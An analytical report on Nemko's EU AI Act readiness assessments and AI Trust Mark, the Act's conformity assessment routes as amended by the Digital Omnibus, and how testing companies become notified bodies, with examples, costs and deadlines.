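# Nemko's EU AI Act readiness assessments and possible role as a notified body

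## Nemko and the AI Act's system of conformity assessment

Nemko is a Norwegian group that tests and certifies products. The Norwegian government founded it in 1933 as Norges Elektriske Materiellkontroll, an inspection body for electrical equipment, and it became an independent, self-owned foundation in 1991. It opened offices and laboratories around the world between 1992 and 2003 and added cybersecurity services in 2020. These dates come from the slides for Nemko Digital's April 2026 webinar, *EU AI Act & Omnibus*, which also list more than 850 employees, 28 locations on three continents and 7,000 customers in 80 countries.

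The Nemko group set up its AI unit, Nemko Digital, in 2024. The unit's AI experts work from Amsterdam, according to Nemko's *Supporting the rise of products with embedded AI* (2025). The unit sells help with the EU's AI Act, including readiness assessments (voluntary reviews of how far a company or system is from meeting the law) and a private certification label, the AI Trust Mark.

The AI Act itself requires a different check, called conformity assessment. For some AI systems, the company behind the system must have this check done with a notified body, an organisation that a state has designated for the task and notified to the European Commission. Other parts of Nemko already hold that status under older product laws. A notified body's workload under the AI Act would depend on which systems need an outside check, and most do not.

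### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. It entered into force in August 2024. The European Parliament and Council amended it in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows both the old and the new wording in a marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

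Duties under the Act depend on a company's role. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its professional activity. If a bank buys credit-scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

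The AI Act classifies a system as "high-risk" in two ways. One is by its use. Annex III lists eight areas, including biometrics, education and employment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement itself but must document its reasoning and register the system. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

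An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires a third-party assessment of that product. The Omnibus added a limit that matters to a company that tests electronics. A product does not meet the assessment condition if it needs a third-party assessment only because of radio spectrum or electromagnetic interference, with no effect on health and safety.

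### What the Act demands of a high-risk system

Most of the burden falls on the provider:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and repeats the exercise over the system's whole life. It tests the system against metrics and thresholds that it has fixed beforehand.
- **Data governance (Article 10).** Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider also has to look for harmful biases and correct them.
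- **Technical documentation (Article 11).** The file must exist before the system reaches the market, and an authority or notified body must be able to judge compliance from it. The provider keeps it for ten years.
- **Logging (Article 12).** The system records events automatically. The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Instructions and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14).** Deployers get instructions that state the system's limits, and the people in charge must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop it.
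- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The provider declares the system's accuracy in the instructions.
- **Quality management (Article 17).** Written procedures cover design, testing, data, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and who answers for what.

Once the system passes its conformity assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Most Annex III systems also go into an EU database.

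Few of these requirements set a numerical threshold. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not define what is appropriate for a CV filter. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, are supposed to supply the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a system that follows it is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. If the standards are not delivered, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", which have the same effect. For biometric systems, the status of these standards also determines whether the provider needs a notified body.

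### The assessment routes in Article 43

Article 43(2) requires providers of AI systems in seven of the eight Annex III areas, all except biometrics, to assess their own systems. They follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which does not involve a notified body. The provider of a CV-sorting tool may hire outside advisers, but the legal assessment remains the provider's own.

According to *Recital 125* of the Act, the legislators limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers are experienced in product safety, while other AI systems pose different kinds of risk. One drawback, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, is that internal control involves only a one-time assessment of the quality management system, with no surveillance afterwards. The four work at Germany's national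 accreditation body but do not speak for it. They argue that a single inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning or is hard to predict, so how the organisation behind it handles later surprises matters a good deal.

Point 1 of Annex III, which covers remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, is the exception within that annex. A provider that has applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body under Annex VII. The provider must use a notified body if neither standards nor specifications exist, if it has applied the standards only in part or not at all, or if it has not applied specifications that exist. If the Official Journal has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider must use a notified body for the restricted part. Under Annex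 VII, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and afterwards keeps the quality system under surveillance.

A company might sell stadiums a camera system that compares visitors' faces with a database of banned supporters. (Whether data protection law permits this is a separate question.) This is remote biometric identification because the system identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, against a reference database. The system has to log when each use began and ended, which database it searched, which images produced a match and who verified the result. The stadium may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Before the first sale, the company can assess the system itself if harmonised standards cover all the requirements and it has applied them in full. Otherwise it must use a notified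 body, and it may choose any that is designated for such systems.

If the same company makes a version for the police, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, not a private body such as Nemko. The same rule applies to systems that other law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities will put into service, and to those of EU institutions.

In January 2026, the Official Journal still cited no harmonised standards for the Act. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a study of facial emotion recognition, counted this as one of two gaps between its self-assessment and compliance with the Act. If neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are in place when the rules begin to apply, every provider of a new biometric system for private customers will need a notified body. If the standards are available, providers that apply them in full can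 do without one.

For products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and radio equipment, the provider follows the conformity assessment procedure in the law that governs the product, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. A system that falls under both Section A and Annex III also follows that procedure.

The July 2026 amendment changed what this assessment has to contain. Jacobs and colleagues, who analysed the earlier text, objected that some product-law procedures examine the product but not the organisation behind it. They also warned that the Commission's draft of the Omnibus could lead to an audit of the organisation without an examination of the AI system. The adopted Article 43(3) seems to address both concerns by adding an assessment of the quality management system and keeping the provisions of Annex VII on examining the technical documentation.

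Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council made clear that manufacturers can still do this when the product contains high-risk AI, provided they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Jacobs and colleagues name toys and certain watercraft among the product groups where the need for third-party assessment depends on standards in this way. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, published in April 2026, states that all Annex I systems will require third-party assessment, which is too broad for the law as it now stands.

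Article 43 does not apply to products covered by Section B of Annex I, which include vehicles, aviation products and, since July 2026, machinery. The sectoral laws for these products are to incorporate the AI requirements instead.

On any of the routes in Article 43, a substantial modification of the system means a new assessment.

### What deployers must do instead

Under Article 16, the provider of a high-risk AI system must ensure that it undergoes a conformity assessment. Importers verify that the assessment has taken place, and distributors check for the CE marking and the declaration of conformity. Deployers do not put their systems through conformity assessment. These differences are easy to miss in Nemko Digital's webinar slides, where a one-page overview of the Act ticks provider, deployer, importer and distributor in the high-risk row and gives the obligation as "Must undergo a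 conformity assessment".

Article 26 also places duties on deployers of high-risk AI systems. They must use the system according to its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and make sure any input data they control is relevant and representative. They must monitor the system in use and, if it appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers who use an Annex III system to make or support decisions about people must tell those people.

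Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Before first use, the deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, whom this may affect and harm, who will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong. It then sends the result to the market surveillance authority. No notified body takes part, but a consultancy can help, so deployers are possible customers for Nemko's advice.

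### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The Omnibus moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on the late arrival of standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

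A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. Demand for notified bodies will therefore probably grow gradually after December 2027, as providers introduce new models and redesign existing ones.

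### How many systems need a notified body

Nobody seems to have published the percentage of high-risk systems that providers will assess themselves. *AI Agents Under EU Law* predicts that the "vast majority" of Annex III systems will use internal control, and *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) says providers assess themselves "in most cases". Both papers base this on the law rather than a count of systems. Article 43 supports them for Annex III, because only one of the annex's eight areas can involve a notified body. Within that area, police and migration systems go to public authorities, and good standards would let many of the remaining providers assess themselves.

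The share is likely to be much higher among regulated products, since an AI system becomes high-risk by this route only if the product law already requires third-party assessment. The standards option exempts some of these systems from that assessment, and machinery is no longer in Section A. The remaining systems fall under eleven product laws, and a notified body can work only in the fields for which it is designated.

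Nemko's legally required work would consist of assessing biometric systems for private customers and any products covered by its designations. The Commission can extend Annex VII to the other seven areas of Annex III, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Unless it does, the provider of a hiring tool or an exam scorer may buy advice from Nemko but will not legally need a certificate.

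## What Nemko's readiness assessments establish

A readiness assessment is a voluntary, paid service, and no law prescribes its method. The client and consultant agree on the scope, and the result does not bind any authority. Nemko Digital's *The EU AI Act*, an overview page for prospective clients, recommends such reviews to organisations that want to know how ready they are before planning the rest of the work.

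A company that buys a readiness assessment will probably also hear about ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, Nemko's AI Trust Mark and the conformity assessment the Act requires. Assessors read many of the same documents for all four, but the results carry very different weight.

| | Who issues the result | What the assessor examines | Legal effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness assessment | A consultancy such as Nemko Digital | The gap between current practice and the Act, within the agreed scope | None |
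| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The organisation's management system for AI | None |
| AI Trust Mark | Nemko Digital | The processes and documents behind one product or system | None |
| Conformity assessment | The provider itself or a notified body, depending on the system | The quality management system and the technical documentation | Compulsory before a high-risk system goes on the market |

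ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has working policies, roles and risk procedures, but not that its CV filter, for example, ranks applicants fairly. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), by Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues at institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, points out that the standard contains no procedures for verifying compliance with the Act. Preparing for certification is still useful. The paper cites the standard for all the checks it proposes on risk management and technical documentation. Nemko Digital sells help with this preparation, from staff training to building the whole management system, according to its brochure *AI Trust*.

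### The procedure step by step

Nemko Digital's procedure for the AI Act has three steps: risk categorisation, gap analysis with guidance, and evidence collection and validation. The company's April 2026 webinar slides describe the first step as a must and the other two as dependent on its result.

The consultants first work out whether the client is a provider or a deployer and which risk category the system belongs to. The category often depends on where the client will use the system. Bas Overtoom of Nemko Digital gave the example, in the webinar, of an AI security camera, which may not be high-risk by itself but becomes so at a border or when an employer monitors staff with it. Some cases are hard to classify, and Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's note from June 2026, describes the Commission's classification guidelines as a draft. A market surveillance authority may also disagree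 with Nemko's conclusion. If the system is clearly not high-risk, the client can skip most of the remaining work.

The gap analysis compares what the client already does with what the Act requires. The consultants use interviews, workshops, questionnaires and checklists to examine risk management, data management, technical documentation, human oversight and monitoring after sale. The client then gets recommendations and a plan for carrying them out.

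The procedure also includes an AI impact assessment, and Nemko's pages are inconsistent about whether the law requires one. In *Why Waiting for AI Standards Could Cost You*, Fernández Peñalver (2025), who leads AI governance at Nemko Digital, recommends one "although not mandatory under the AI Act". This is correct for manufacturers, her main audience, but some deployers must assess the impact on fundamental rights under Article 27. Nemko Digital's overview page wrongly extends that duty to every organisation that uses a high-risk system.

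In the third step, the consultants collect evidence to prove compliance or to check whether the client needs a third-party assessment. That need usually depends on the system's risk category, but for biometric systems it depends on how fully the provider has applied the available standards, which the evidence should show.

The slides mention an "evaluation report and evaluation statement" and a "final EU AI Act conformity report" without defining them. The first two probably record the risk category, because the brochure lists reports and statements under the service that determines it. The conformity report seems to come at the end. It is not the EU declaration of conformity, which only the provider can sign.

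A provider that completes all three steps has a classification, a list of gaps, a plan for closing them and evidence it can reuse in its technical documentation. According to the brochure, Nemko also offers model cards (short descriptions of what a model does and how it behaves) and an independent report on compliance.

Deployers can buy the same categorisation and gap analysis, but other services probably matter more to them. Nemko Digital offers to draw up an inventory of the AI systems an organisation uses, assess its suppliers and train its staff. The courses cover AI literacy basics, the AI Act, ethics and generative AI at work. This training can help a deployer meet the Article 26 requirement that competent people oversee high-risk systems.

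### The AI Trust Mark

The AI Trust Mark differs from a readiness assessment mainly by giving the client a label to put on a product. Nemko Digital introduced the mark in South Korea, in partnership with the Korean Standards Association (KSA), before its worldwide release (Fernández Peñalver, 2025, *Global AI trust certification*).

Nemko Digital first assigns the system to a risk class: R1 (low), R2 (limited) or R3 (high). The client may choose a stricter class but not a more lenient one. Assessors then interview staff and review documents, and the client has to close any gaps they find. An independent reviewer validates the result, and Nemko Digital issues the mark with a final report. A spot assessment follows after one year and a re-assessment after two, according to slides by Fernández (2025), *Nemko’s Trust Mark bridges the gap*. The slides do not specify whether the independent reviewer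 comes from outside Nemko.

Nemko says its review excludes direct testing of the AI system, which Nemko Digital lists as a separate service. It also says that a client that must comply with a specific AI regulation needs a further verification step "with an accredited body" after obtaining the mark. This warning is too broad for the AI Act, since most Annex III systems need no outside body.

Overtoom also told the webinar audience that the mark "is not the same as a conformity assessment" by a notified body. He said Nemko was "becoming a notified body" for the AI Act but did not yet have that status, and that a client could eventually get both the mark and the assessment from Nemko at the same time. Offering both would have to comply with the Act's ban on consultancy by notified bodies.

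### Is the mark "fully aligned" with the Act?

Fernández's slides describe the R3 criteria as "fully aligned" with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The criteria's headings closely match the Act's. Seven of the nine criteria correspond to Articles 9 to 15, and the other two cover quality management and monitoring after sale.

Nemko Digital's April 2026 list of provider obligations has twelve entries. The nine criteria omit four of them: accessibility, conformity assessment, registration in the EU database and cooperation with regulators. Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark*, a case study about Samsung, goes further than the slides and claims that R3 covers "the full set" of obligations for high-risk systems. That cannot be right, because a private mark does not replace a conformity assessment or register a system in the EU database.

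Criteria are also hard to align in detail with requirements that are still vague. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards. It later moved the deadline from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a presentation from the Council of the EU. The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management systems for providers. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after it was cited in the Official Journal.

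EN 18286 gives providers an official standard for their procedures, but it doesn't specify how accurate a CV filter should be or how to measure its bias. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a broader suite of standards. No second standard seems to have been cited yet, and the Commission has to review each standard's content against the Act before citing it. So for now, a provider of biometric systems could not rely on harmonised standards alone to avoid a notified body.

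According to Fernández's slides, the R3 criteria will be updated as new information about the standards comes out. The description of the mark in *The AI Trust Mark* (Fernández Peñalver, 2026) dates from June, before CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286. A buyer should therefore ask which version of the criteria Nemko would apply.

The lack of testing is a bigger limitation. Buscemi and colleagues sorted the requirements for high-risk systems into eleven groups and proposed ways to verify each. They distinguish controls, which concern processes and documents, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven of their methods for human oversight are controls, and so are all four for quality management. For robustness and accuracy, five of the seven are tests:

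- stress tests with extreme loads or unusual cases
- checks for changes in the incoming data
- deliberate fault injection
- simulated attacks
- checks that the system's confidence scores match its actual performance

Two of the researchers' five methods for fairness are also tests. One checks for groups under-represented in the data, and the other compares results across protected groups. The researchers do not present their mapping as exhaustive or binding, and others might classify the methods differently.

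Still, the mapping gives a fair idea of what an R3 mark can establish. Assessors who review documents can judge whether a provider has a sensible oversight procedure, confirm that it tested for bias, see what it measured and check whether it met its own thresholds. But they cannot confirm that the measurements are right without repeating at least some of them. A provider that assesses its own system under Annex VI has no outside tester either, but under Annex VII, a notified body that is not satisfied with the provider's tests must carry out adequate tests itself.

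### A CV-screening tool and the employer that uses it

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain wants to use it. Both hire Nemko Digital.

The first step is short for the software company because recruitment is an Annex III use and the tool profiles people, which rules out the exemption for minor tasks. The gap analysis might find that the company keeps good logs but didn't set an accuracy threshold before testing and hasn't compared how the tool ranks men and women. The company gets a plan for fixing these gaps and help organising the evidence. It could also apply for the R3 mark.

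The company must still do the legal assessment itself, from checking its quality management system to signing the declaration of conformity and registering the tool. It can use Nemko's report as supporting material. It also needs figures for accuracy and bias, which it must produce itself or get by buying a separate testing service. If the tool penalizes older applicants, the company remains responsible whether or not the tool has a mark.

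The supermarket chain needs less. An inventory may show that one of its regional offices already uses a different screening tool. The supplier check would cover the software company's declaration of conformity, instructions and accuracy figures, and the training would teach recruiters when to overrule a ranking.

The chain has all the duties of a deployer under Article 26, including telling workers' representatives and applicants about the tool. As a private retailer, it does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, though a city council using the same tool would have to.

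Both companies would be paying Nemko for expertise, and perhaps for something to show to customers.

### Clients, results and prices

The best-documented client is Samsung Electronics, which obtained the AI Trust Mark in March 2026 for a remote service for home appliances. In about 120 countries, the service monitors connected appliances and lets technicians diagnose faults and adjust software. Samsung was the first organisation to receive the mark, according to Fernández Peñalver's June 2026 article. She adds that others have begun the process but does not name them.

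Nemko Digital determined the risk class, KSA carried out on-site interviews and reviewed documents, and Nemko Digital then issued the mark. The case study calls this an independent assessment, but it also says Nemko Digital supported Samsung "throughout the full AI Trust Mark certification journey", so the company that issued the mark had also helped Samsung get it. KSA's role makes the assessment somewhat more independent, but KSA is Nemko's partner in the scheme and also gave Samsung a certificate of its own, AI+, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' 'Remote Diagnosis for Home Appliances' Service Becomes First in Korea*.

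The case study does not give the risk class. Annex III does not mention remote diagnosis of appliances, so the project may reveal little about how Nemko handles an R3 system. The reported benefits are better internal alignment, a governance framework that Samsung can reuse and more consumer trust, but none of them is measured. The only figure is a possible 10–15% increase in sales, which Nemko Digital attributes to unnamed "comparable certification schemes". The Digital Today report on the award relays Samsung's announcement. Nemko is the only source for how the assessment went and what it achieved.

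Nemko Digital does not seem to publish prices for a gap analysis or the mark, but two of its promotions give a rough indication. *Win Your AI / Digital Risk Assessment* offers as a prize a preliminary risk assessment under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, valued at €2,800 and including a 45-minute session with advisers. *From webinar insights to action* gives the same value for a single call with an AI Act expert. Companies tend to overvalue their own prizes, and a full review of a high-risk system would surely cost more than a call.

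Both pages also name Panasonic, LG, Jotron, Wärtsilä and Kärcher beside Samsung as customers who trust Nemko, but do not show which of them bought AI services.

### Acting now or waiting

At the webinar on 21 April 2026, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the postponement, Overtoom described four ways to respond. In a live poll, 40% of the audience chose full compliance as soon as possible, 30% preferred to wait, 22% wanted to take only steps that would be useful in any case, and 10% hoped to use AI trust as a selling point. Nemko Digital did not publish the number of voters, and people who attend a compliance webinar are probably more interested in compliance than most.

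**Proactive compliance** means continuing to prepare as if the original dates still applied. Overtoom argued that a good implementation easily takes six to ten months. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, so a provider planning to launch a new hiring tool around then should start by early February 2027 to allow ten months. On the same estimate, a manufacturer of an Annex I product has until about October 2027 to start. Providers that need a notified body should allow more time. The drawback is that later standards may force a company to redo some of its work.

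**No-regret moves** are steps that make sense whatever the law's timetable, so the postponement hardly affects the case for them. Nemko Digital lists an AI inventory, risk classification, clear responsibilities, transparency and training, incident management, supplier checks and a review of business risks. Overtoom's example of a business risk was an AI system that plans shipments, which would probably be low-risk under the Act but could make errors that cost a company millions a day. For providers of high-risk systems, a quality management system based on EN 18286 now belongs on the list too. These steps look like the best option for most companies because they are useful in themselves and most do not depend on unfinished standards.

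Nemko's least preferred option is to wait and see. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act and Digital Omnibus Update* (2026) called waiting for the Omnibus "a risk, not a strategy". Companies that did wait got 16 more months to comply for Annex III systems and another year for Annex I products. Waiting also suits a provider whose existing model can stay on the market without an assessment until its design changes significantly.

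The best argument against waiting is what happened with the Radio Equipment Directive. Fernández Peñalver recalls that many manufacturers waited for its standards to come out, then found that implementation took longer than expected and that conformity assessments became a bottleneck. She gives no figures, but the same could easily happen with biometric systems if few notified bodies are available.

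Nemko's advice to start early has not depended much on the deadlines. On 17 November 2025, Fernández Peñalver urged companies to act because the deadlines were "fixed". Four days later, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Delay* (2025) presented a proposed postponement as an opportunity to build up governance. Both pieces of advice may be sound, but Nemko also earns more when clients start sooner.

**Strategic differentiation** means going beyond the law and advertising it, for instance with the AI Trust Mark. The postponement may help by reducing competition for private marks, since providers of hiring tools have no AI Act conformity assessment to cite until December 2027. But the evidence for a commercial benefit consists of one named client and a sales figure from unnamed schemes. A company that buys the R3 mark now may also face different criteria at its re-assessment in two years, when more of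 the standards should be available.

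## How a body is designated under the AI Act, and by when

Overtoom said in April 2026 that Nemko was "becoming a notified body", a status that only public authorities can grant. A national authority has to approve the company, and the European Commission and the other member states can object.

Companies tend to blur accreditation, designation and notification in their announcements. Accreditation is a national accreditation body's confirmation that an organisation is competent to do a defined set of tasks. Designation is a decision by a notifying authority in the organisation's own country that the organisation meets the AI Act's requirements for notified bodies. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states of the decision. An organisation can be accredited for years without being designated, and it can also be designated without accreditation, though notification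 then takes longer.

### From application to public list

Articles 28 to 36 set out the procedure, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows them as amended. Every member state must have at least one notifying authority, but may leave the assessment and monitoring of applicants to its national accreditation body. The authority may not sell conformity assessments or consultancy, and the officials who decide on a notification must not be the ones who assessed the applicant.

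A testing company applies to the responsible authority in the member state where it is established. Its application describes the assessment activities it plans to carry out, the procedures it would use and the types of AI system for which it claims competence. It includes an accreditation certificate if it has one, and any valid documents from designations under other EU laws. Without a certificate, it must supply all the evidence the authority needs to check and monitor it.

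The authority then checks the applicant against Article 31. Besides independence, the article requires suitable cybersecurity, liability insurance and enough permanent staff, including legal staff, who understand the relevant AI systems, their data and the Act's requirements. If the Official Journal cites harmonised standards for notified bodies, an applicant that meets them is presumed to fulfil the requirements they cover.

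If the applicant passes, the authority enters the notification in the Commission's electronic system. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence. If none of them objects in that time, the company can start work as a notified body. Otherwise, the Commission consults the member state and the company and decides whether the authorisation is justified. Articles 28 to 30 set no time limit for the authority's own assessment, which is probably the longest part.

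The Commission gives each notified body a single identification number for all EU laws, and publishes a list of the bodies notified under the AI Act and their activities. A customer cannot tell from the number whether a body is notified under the AI Act, and has to check the list for that and for the activities covered. For example, the Dutch company of BSI, a British standards and certification group, is already notified body 2797 and would keep that number if it were notified under the AI Act. A body that later wants to add activities has to go through the application and notification steps again.

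### The codes in Annex XIV

A designation covers only certain types of AI system. The Digital Omnibus added Annex XIV, with codes that applicants and authorities must use to describe those types.

| Code group | What it identifies | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | The product law that applies | Eleven, one for each law in Section A of Annex I |
| AIB | The kind of biometric system | Three: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition |
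| AIH | The underlying technology | Eight, including text, images and video, generative AI and emerging technologies |

The AIH codes combine with the other two groups. The stadium camera system that looks for banned supporters would come under AIB 0201 (remote biometric identification) and AIH 0204 (images and video). Software that infers a caller's emotions from their voice would come under AIB 0203 and AIH 0202 (signals and audio). A body might be very good at assessing the camera system but have nobody qualified to assess the voice software.

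Some systems will be hard to assign to a single code. AIH 0301 covers systems based on general-purpose AI models, and AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Many AI agents run on general-purpose models, so they seem to fit both codes, and a cautious applicant would ask for both. The Commission can add, remove or move codes as the technology changes.

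### What the Omnibus changed for existing notified bodies

Under the Omnibus, an organisation that seeks designation under both the AI Act and a Section A product law can submit a single application and go through one unified assessment. Existing notified bodies can also use this procedure when they apply for designation under the AI Act, so that they don't have to prove the same things twice. They apply to the authority that handles their product law, and that authority also acts for the AI Act unless the member state has chosen another.

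The single application depends on whether the product law itself provides for such a procedure. In its position paper on the Commission's draft, *BSI Group recommendations for the AI omnibus* (2026), BSI argued that some product laws do not, and that an application under the Medical Devices Regulation must specify activities "as defined in this Regulation". The adopted text keeps the condition, so the single application may not help much until the EU amends the product laws.

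Another change, which does not depend on the product laws, lets a body with designations under several Section A laws apply only once for the AI Act. The resulting designation counts for all of those laws, for instance those on radio equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. The technology codes presumably still limit what the body may assess. Biometric systems are outside Section A, so a body that wants to assess them has to show competence for the AIB codes as well.

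Applicants may also reuse documents and certificates from their existing designations. The original Act already allowed this, and the Omnibus adds that such documents may "expedite" the procedure as well as support it. BSI expected limited savings because existing designations do not fully address the datasets, bias, logs and human oversight involved in an AI assessment. It wanted authorities to treat the AI Act as an extension of a body's existing scope and to assess only the additional skills. The legislators did not go that far, and the unified assessment must still establish that the body meets the requirements of both laws while avoiding unnecessary duplication.

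Designation could also bring in some work from the Commission. Its AI Office is now responsible for third-party assessments of certain high-risk systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission must entrust these assessments to designated notified bodies, whereas the draft said only that it "may". The provider pays the body directly. BSI had asked for clear criteria for choosing among the bodies, but the adopted article contains none. The market will probably be small and consist mostly of biometric systems, since Annex I products are excluded when the AI Office's supervision is based on the model and system having the same provider.

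### The transitional power and the January 2028 deadline

Under Article 43(3), a body already notified under a Section A law can assess high-risk AI in the products that law covers before it is designated under the AI Act. It can do so only if an authority checked its independence, impartiality, professional competence and staff expertise against four paragraphs of Article 31 as part of its existing notification.

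The condition on staff could be difficult to meet. As BSI noted, authorities checked whether the staff of medical device bodies could assess medical devices. They did not check for the AI skills in Article 31, because the AI Act did not yet exist. On a strict reading, many experienced bodies would not qualify. An authority might be more lenient with a body that has certified AI-based devices for years, but the law requires evidence from the existing notification.

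Bodies notified under Section A laws must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. This date falls between the two dates on which the high-risk rules start to apply:

- 2 December 2027: Annex III systems, including biometrics
- 28 January 2028: last day for existing product bodies to apply
- 2 August 2028: AI in Annex I products

The transitional power covers only assessments under the product laws, so it does not apply to biometrics. A private body needs a full designation to assess a face recognition system, and should preferably have it well before December 2027.

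If a body applies on the last day, its authority has about six months to act before the rules for products start. If the body has no accreditation certificate, the objection period takes up two of those months, so the authority must finish by early June. That might be manageable for one application, but it would be much harder if dozens of bodies waited until January and applied to the same few officials.

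It is also unclear whether a body can keep assessing AI while it waits for a decision. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power to assess AI. Recital 18 of the Omnibus, however, describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If so, the power would expire about six months before manufacturers have to comply, and would help only those who wanted a certificate early. Only the article is binding, so a body that applied in time can probably carry on. BSI had asked the legislators to clarify what bodies could do during the 18 months, but this point is still unresolved. The safest course for a product body is to apply well before 2028.

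A body that misses the deadline can still apply later, but it could not rely on the transitional power in the meantime.

### Where designation stands in late 2026

The Act's rules on notifying authorities and notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025. Many countries were late, and the Commission's Omnibus proposal listed delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies among the main problems. The Commission also planned guidelines on the competences these bodies need and on the designation procedure.

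There is no clear public count of the authorities that can already process an application. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, keeps an overview of national authorities, but still called it a work in progress in June 2026. Besides being named, an authority needs procedures and staff who can judge whether a testing company understands AI.

It is also unclear which bodies, if any, are on the Commission's AI Act list. DEKRA and BSI have made progress, but they have announced accreditation, not designation.

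DEKRA, a German testing and certification company, announced on 10 March 2026 that it was the first certification body accredited for biometric AI systems under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council (RvA) granted the accreditation, which covers all three types in Annex XIV. DEKRA would also need designation and notification to carry out the legally required assessment as a notified body, so its description of itself as "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" of these systems (DEKRA, 2026) is overstated if it refers to that assessment.

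Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced a "temporary accreditation" from the same Dutch body for the same three types, but did not explain why it was temporary. *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (BSI, 2025) had been clearer about BSI's legal status in October 2025, stating that it was "not operative as an AI Notified Body" but was working towards designation. BSI has begun selling other AI services without waiting for designation. In October 2026 it launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management, as Singal (2026) reported in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

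BSI's fee list indicates what an assessment by a notified body may cost. The application fee is €6,535 for a company with up to ten sites. Examining the technical documentation, datasets and models costs €4,356 a day at the standard rate and takes at least three days, and the audit of the quality management system costs €2,390 a day. With a three-day examination, a two-day audit and the lowest annual management fee (€2,720), the total is about €27,100. A small company would pay about €23,000 after a 15% discount. A complex system or incomplete documentation would take more days.

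### Team-NB's warning about capacity

Medical device certifiers were among the first to warn of a shortage of notified bodies. Their European association, Team-NB (2025), told the Commission in October 2025 that a shortage would weaken enforcement, delay innovative products and widen the differences between member states. Its members had already been through a similar designation process under the EU's medical device laws.

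According to Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, Team-NB also argued that unclear rules would lead manufacturers to submit incomplete applications, which take up more of the assessors' time. It worried about the cost of hiring specialists and suggested that officials consider compensating notified bodies. Its main request was to use the existing frameworks for appointing notified bodies, since its members already certify products with AI under authorities' supervision.

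Team-NB has an interest in a cheaper procedure for its members, but the concern about capacity is plausible, especially in a new field such as biometrics, where a body needs AI expertise and the authority needs staff who can assess it.

The legislators respond in recital 17 of the Omnibus, without mentioning Team-NB. They wanted the single application and unified assessment to "facilitate, support and expedite" designation while keeping the same level of scrutiny. The transitional power and later start dates also give bodies more time. Team-NB got much of the simplification it wanted, but not automatic designation, and the Omnibus does not seem to offer any compensation.

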